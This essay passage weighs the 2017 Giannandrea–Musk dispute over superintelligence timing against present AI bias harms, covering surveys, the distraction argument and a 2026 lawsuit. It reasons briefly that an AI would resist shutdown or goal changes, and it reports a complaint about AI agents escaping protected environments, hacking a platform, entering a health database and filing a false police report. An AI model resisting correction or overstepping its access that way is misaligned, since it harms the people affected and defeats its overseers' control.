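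Giannandrea gave no date for superintelligence, but Musk has given several. In a November 2014 comment on the website Edge, later deleted, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes him as saying that he did not mean narrow AI. "Seriously dangerous" is open to some interpretation, but the ten years ended in 2024 without anything like the catastrophe he had described.

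*Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads* (Lepitak, 2018) reports that Musk predicted at SXSW that autonomous cars would be on the road by the following year. At the end of May 2022, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would probably arrive by 2029. Fortune (2022) pointed out that the self-driving taxis he had promised had still not arrived. By April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). That date passed too, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026.

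Musk's short-range forecasts have failed, and those failures count against him in any judgment that Giannandrea was right about timing. But the period Musk forecast during their dispute, 2030 to 2040, has not arrived, and that forecast now looks better than the survey's.

### Starting before the danger is close

Musk's argument to the governors, that rules made after the first disaster would come too late, does not depend on superintelligence being near. However far off superintelligence is, waiting for a warning that everybody accepts is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to build safeguards before superintelligence arrives.

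Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2057, forty years after Giannandrea spoke, that safeguards take 15 years to build, and that clear signs appear five years ahead. People who wait for the signs start in 2052 and finish in 2067, ten years late. If they had known the date, they could have safely waited until 2042, so a long lead time alone is no reason to start at once. But they don't know the date, and if superintelligence came in 2030, even safeguards started in 2017 would be two years late. If the signs instead appear 20 years ahead, people can safely wait for them.

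Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of research on the dangers of AI, argued in the same month as Knight's report that no agreed warning would ever come. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He also gives examples of inventors who misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later. Yudkowsky argues that people who call an advance "decades away" usually mean that they cannot see how to achieve it, and that it feels much the same to them whether it is two years away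 or fifty.

Yudkowsky had asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 or 60%. Within months, results on the test improved unexpectedly, though they fell short of 80%.

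Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and Yudkowsky admits that plenty of people have said "fifty years" about something that did take fifty years. His argument applies as much to Musk as to the sceptics, because if nobody can time AI more than a year or two ahead, there is very little reason to trust Musk's dates.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told Metz that the idea that people should already worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. He later proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was coming. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that this works only if the signs leave ample time before AGI arrives.

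The survey supports Etzioni up to a point, because few respondents thought the danger from advanced AI was urgent, though most thought it was a real problem. Grace and colleagues showed respondents Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Still, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

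Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought things would get serious "in the decades to come" and wanted to use the "downtime, when things are calm" to prepare. Someone at Google could therefore agree with Giannandrea about timing and still want to start preparing.

Early work can be wasted, and early rules may cover the wrong technology. In 2018, according to Metz, the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed that the self-teaching methods behind AlphaGo offered a path to superintelligence. A regulator who had believed them and written detailed rules for programs that play against themselves would have missed ChatGPT, which learned mostly by predicting text. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules early, but a weaker reason not to prepare in other ways. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) reports that Musk, at SXSW,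 asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight". Officials who had spent the first few years learning how the technology worked could have adjusted their plans when it changed.

### December 2026

AI has since done things that the researchers of 2016 thought were far off. They gave machines even odds of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, within about 34 years. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is a different test, for school pupils, but it is a similar kind of contest, and the result came about 25 years before the date the researchers had given for the Putnam.

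Nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence, and forecasters still disagree widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that the full automation of work will take decades. These forecasts are about different things, and superintelligence would be a further step beyond AGI. Still, even several decades would be much shorter than the 122 years in the 2016 survey.

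Giannandrea was therefore right that superintelligence was not imminent in 2017. Even if it arrived next year, it would have been ten years away, which few people would call imminent. His confidence was less justified. It would be unfair to blame him for not seeing more in a translation paper than the paper claimed. But when he dismissed other people's concern, he relied on the weakness of the machines he worked with, which was poor evidence of how fast they would improve.

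Apple hired Giannandrea in April 2018 and later made him senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy. In March 2025 it reportedly removed him from oversight of Siri, its voice assistant, and that December it announced that he would retire in early 2026. He appears to have made no public statement about superintelligence or existential risk since leaving Google, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind.

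In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a company that builds the technology he had warned about. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

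The endorsement does not by itself oblige xAI to do anything. In 2017 Musk told the governors that companies would not slow down unless a regulator made them all do it, and in September 2026 there was still no regulator with that power. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Hassabis, who had wanted to use the calm years to prepare, also backed the call.

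## Whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other

In 2017 biased systems were already harming people, and superintelligence was not imminent. Giannandrea was broadly right about both. But these facts don't give anyone a reason to worry about bias *instead*. That conclusion needs two more premises, the third and fourth below:

1. AI systems already in use make biased decisions that harm people.
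2. Superintelligence is not imminent.
3. A danger that is not imminent needs little attention now.
4. Attention to superintelligence reduces attention to bias.
5. So people should worry about bias instead of superintelligence.

Giannandrea hinted that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other when he complained of "way too much airtime", because airtime is limited. The headline writers who told readers to forget killer robots assumed the same trade-off.

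Even when the attention in question is airtime, less coverage of superintelligence would not obviously mean more coverage of bias. Suppose a news programme runs ten items a month on AI, four of them about superintelligence. If the editor drops those four, the time might go to biased algorithms, driverless cars or football. If the editor keeps them, they might draw so many viewers to the subject that the programme starts running twenty items a month on AI. A fixed research budget for the social effects of AI is closer to a real trade-off, but dividing it well still requires comparing how much good the next dollar would do on each problem, and Giannandrea said nothing about that.

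### An argument older than Knight's report

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in a 2015 book that the real problem with computers was that they were "too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a fuller case in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She named Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and called the hand-wringing over their warnings a distraction from the discrimination that developers were building into software. This is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms.

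Boing Boing reprinted a later passage in which Crawford made a point that Giannandrea never did. Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and perhaps for them a smarter machine was the biggest threat. But "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". On this view, people rank the dangers differently partly because they face different ones.

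That October Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, addressed researchers in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment in *Nature*. The two had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI. They complained that hospitals and courts were using AI without an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. One of their examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care.

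Someone who searched that data for prejudice would find nothing wrong, because the explanation lies in how the hospital works. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for studies of the institutions around a system, and designers and governments to have the option of not building one. Giannandrea's request for openness about training data was much more modest. Neither he nor Crawford and Calo measured how much fear of superintelligence had distracted anyone.

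MIT Technology Review had also covered the argument about timing before Knight's report. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, the sceptic from the Allen Institute, asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who answered chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in the magazine that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

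In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also quoted Bostrom as saying that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not change his position.

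So when Giannandrea told the same magazine eleven months later that superintelligence was not imminent, he was denying a claim that the leading academics on the other side had not made. They rejected the third premise, which he did not defend.

### After 2017

Others soon drew the same contrast between killer robots and bias. In a January commentary in Fortune (2018), the writer complained that *Terminator* scenarios "distract us from addressing the immediate threats posed by AI", chiefly biased data and a lack of diversity in the field. The AI researcher Richard Socher (2019) made the contrast in the title of an article for the World Economic Forum, *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is*.

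There is little evidence that either piece drew on Knight's report, and few later works seem to refer to it. In 2018 a writer for The Robot Report, a trade publication, quoted Giannandrea on biased data in an article that discussed machines caring for old people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the distraction argument back to before ChatGPT, citing Crawford and Calo. Knight was not the first to set the two dangers against each other, since Crawford had already done so and had named Musk on one side.

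Many of the best-known statements of the argument date from 2023, after ChatGPT had put both kinds of worry in the news. That June, *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as not constructive, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. At a digital rights conference the same month, Timnit Gebru, who had argued with Yann LeCun about biased data in 2020, called talk of existential risk a diversion. In her book *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini, who had studied racial disparities in facial recognition with Gebru, criticised the focus on existential risk.

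### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected such statements from the press and rebuilt them as a formal argument. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
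- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms if it has these effects. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase, and investors' money can pay for work on either danger. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in arguments over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive publicly called them "unacceptable"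 rather than steering the discussion away from bias. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported". That is fair to the argument as they wrote it, but a critic can rely on a weaker one. They show that nobody has good evidence that talk of existential risk causes these effects, but they don't show that it has no such effects. They point out that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, but it might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction. Newsom vetoed the bill only after legislators had spent months on it. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

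They concede some trade-offs are possible. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to clean bias and abuse out of their training data, while someone worried about existential risk may think this does nothing to reduce that risk. A developer with a limited number of engineers would have to choose which concern to work on.

### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

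The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

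| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

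The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but, on the whole, no less worried about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as the more likely of the two.

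This is good evidence against one version of the argument, in which frightening stories about the future reduce the public's concern about the present. It cannot settle the versions that matter most to Crawford and Calo. A participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. The participants were also not the people who make those decisions. And by 2024 they had been reading about AI and extinction for at least a year, so five more headlines may have had little further effect.

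Hoes claimed no more than this, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study less carefully, as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

### Who gains from each worry

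Knight noted in MIT Technology Review that Google had an interest in the issue of bias. The company was promoting cloud machine-learning services that businesses could use without much expertise, and this might make bias more likely. Knight thought this gave Giannandrea good reason to raise the subject, and that sellers of such services should also offer tools for finding bias.

A more suspicious reader could question Giannandrea's dismissal of killer robots, since a company that hopes to profit from advanced AI has a reason to make its dangers sound remote. Governments seldom regulate remote dangers. Tobacco companies encouraged doubt that smoking caused cancer for much the same purpose. Zuckerberg, who called doomsday warnings irresponsible in 2017, had this interest, as did Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company. Swoboda and colleagues quote Schmidt's response in 2016 to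 the idea that AI might wipe people out: "Don’t you think humans would notice this happening?" Schmidt expected people to turn the computers off.

Later critics were instead suspicious of the warnings about existential risk. Gebru pointed out that some of the people giving them had invested heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies use such warnings to look responsible and so reduce pressure to fix the harm they are already doing. *Nature*'s editors thought that tales of an all-powerful machine encourage nations to race to build one, which brings in investment and weakens calls for regulation.

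A wish to avoid regulation could lead a company to play existential risk either down or up, so that motive doesn't explain much. By 2023 Schmidt was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. Two people at Google also differed in 2017, when Demis Hassabis wanted to prepare for dangers decades away and Giannandrea complained about the airtime those dangers got.

A belief isn't false just because Google gains from it, but motive does matter when there is only the speaker's word to go on. Giannandrea's view that superintelligence was not imminent drew on inside knowledge of Google's systems, so a listener had reason to check it with people who had no commercial stake in the question. The case for either danger, however, doesn't depend on a company's word. Reporters and academics documented bias in COMPAS and in the health-care algorithm, and Bostrom and Russell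 argued from universities that superintelligence could be dangerous.

### Whether the two dangers share a root

If bias and hostile superintelligence came from the same fault, work on one would help with the other, and there would be much less of a trade-off between them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suggested something like this at the September 2017 symposium. According to Weinberger's notes, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the source of bias*, he discussed the "value alignment problem", the question of how to build AI that has human values. He argued that AI systems already have human values because they learn from human data, and that the problem is that those values are "off".

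Agüera y Arcas's examples were systems that judge people by their faces. One paper claimed to detect criminality without human bias, though it relied on biased data, and a company called Faception claimed to recognise paedophiles and people with high IQs. Another system guessed from photographs whether people were gay or straight. Agüera y Arcas surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and found that people attracted to the same sex were more likely to wear glasses. He also found differences in facial hair, make-up and tans, so the system might have been detecting how people presented themselves rather than the shape of their faces. He had little sympathy for Bostrom's book, which he compared to an earlier panic about machines that reproduced works of art.

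He had a point, because both dangers can arise when people give a machine the wrong target, such as cost in the health-care algorithm. Dafoe and Russell similarly describe the existential danger as the unpredictable and perhaps irreversible result of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Swoboda and colleagues use the example of King Midas, who, like the hospital, got exactly what he had asked for. Everything he touched turned to gold, so he could not eat. Regularly checking whether the target is what people really want would help with both dangers.

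But the hospital's algorithm did nothing to stop anyone replacing it. Obermeyer and colleagues chose a different target and fitted new programs. The usual argument for existential risk rests on the assumption that a system would resist such a change, because a machine pursuing almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off or gives it a different one. Better data on Black patients would not prevent that resistance.

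Learning from human data is also not enough to make a machine pursue human values. A system could learn from the writings of saints, predict accurately what a saint would want, and still pursue something else. A root shared by the two dangers does not cover deliberate misuse either, because someone who gets an AI to help design a deadly virus has given it the target they intended.

### The two camps in 2026

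Sceptics are still responding to predictions of AI catastrophe. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examined the claims of two publications from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predict that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, revive Crawford and Calo's "blind spot" metaphor to criticise scholars who debate whether robots could have rights. They think people hurt by biased algorithms need moral concern more than the hypothetical machines now receiving it. Unlike the headline writers of 2017, they expressly reject the "zero-sum" reading, in which attention to one subject must displace attention to the other.

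People who want the public to take existential risk seriously also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people grow more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. This fits the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected.

The clearest sign of convergence is a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX Super Intelligence. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, described them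 as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. In 2017 one might have expected such groups to side with those who stressed present harms. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with harm already done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Others got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

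The plaintiffs then quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers AI may bring. They cite Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" and Zuckerberg's statement about making sure that "humanity maintains control over superintelligence", although Zuckerberg once called talk like Musk's irresponsible. They comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also object that the systems are "black boxes" that the companies do not fully understand. Giannandrea gave a similar reason for refusing to trust a medical program.

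If any of these executives talked about extinction to avoid scrutiny, the strategy has not worked, since the plaintiffs are now using their statements against them. Swoboda and colleagues had called it risky because it would probably make the public and policymakers more worried about AI.

The harms listed at the start of the complaint do not include biased decisions. The plaintiffs are concerned with what the newest models do when people lose control of them, and an order against new models would not affect a program like COMPAS or the software that hospitals already use.
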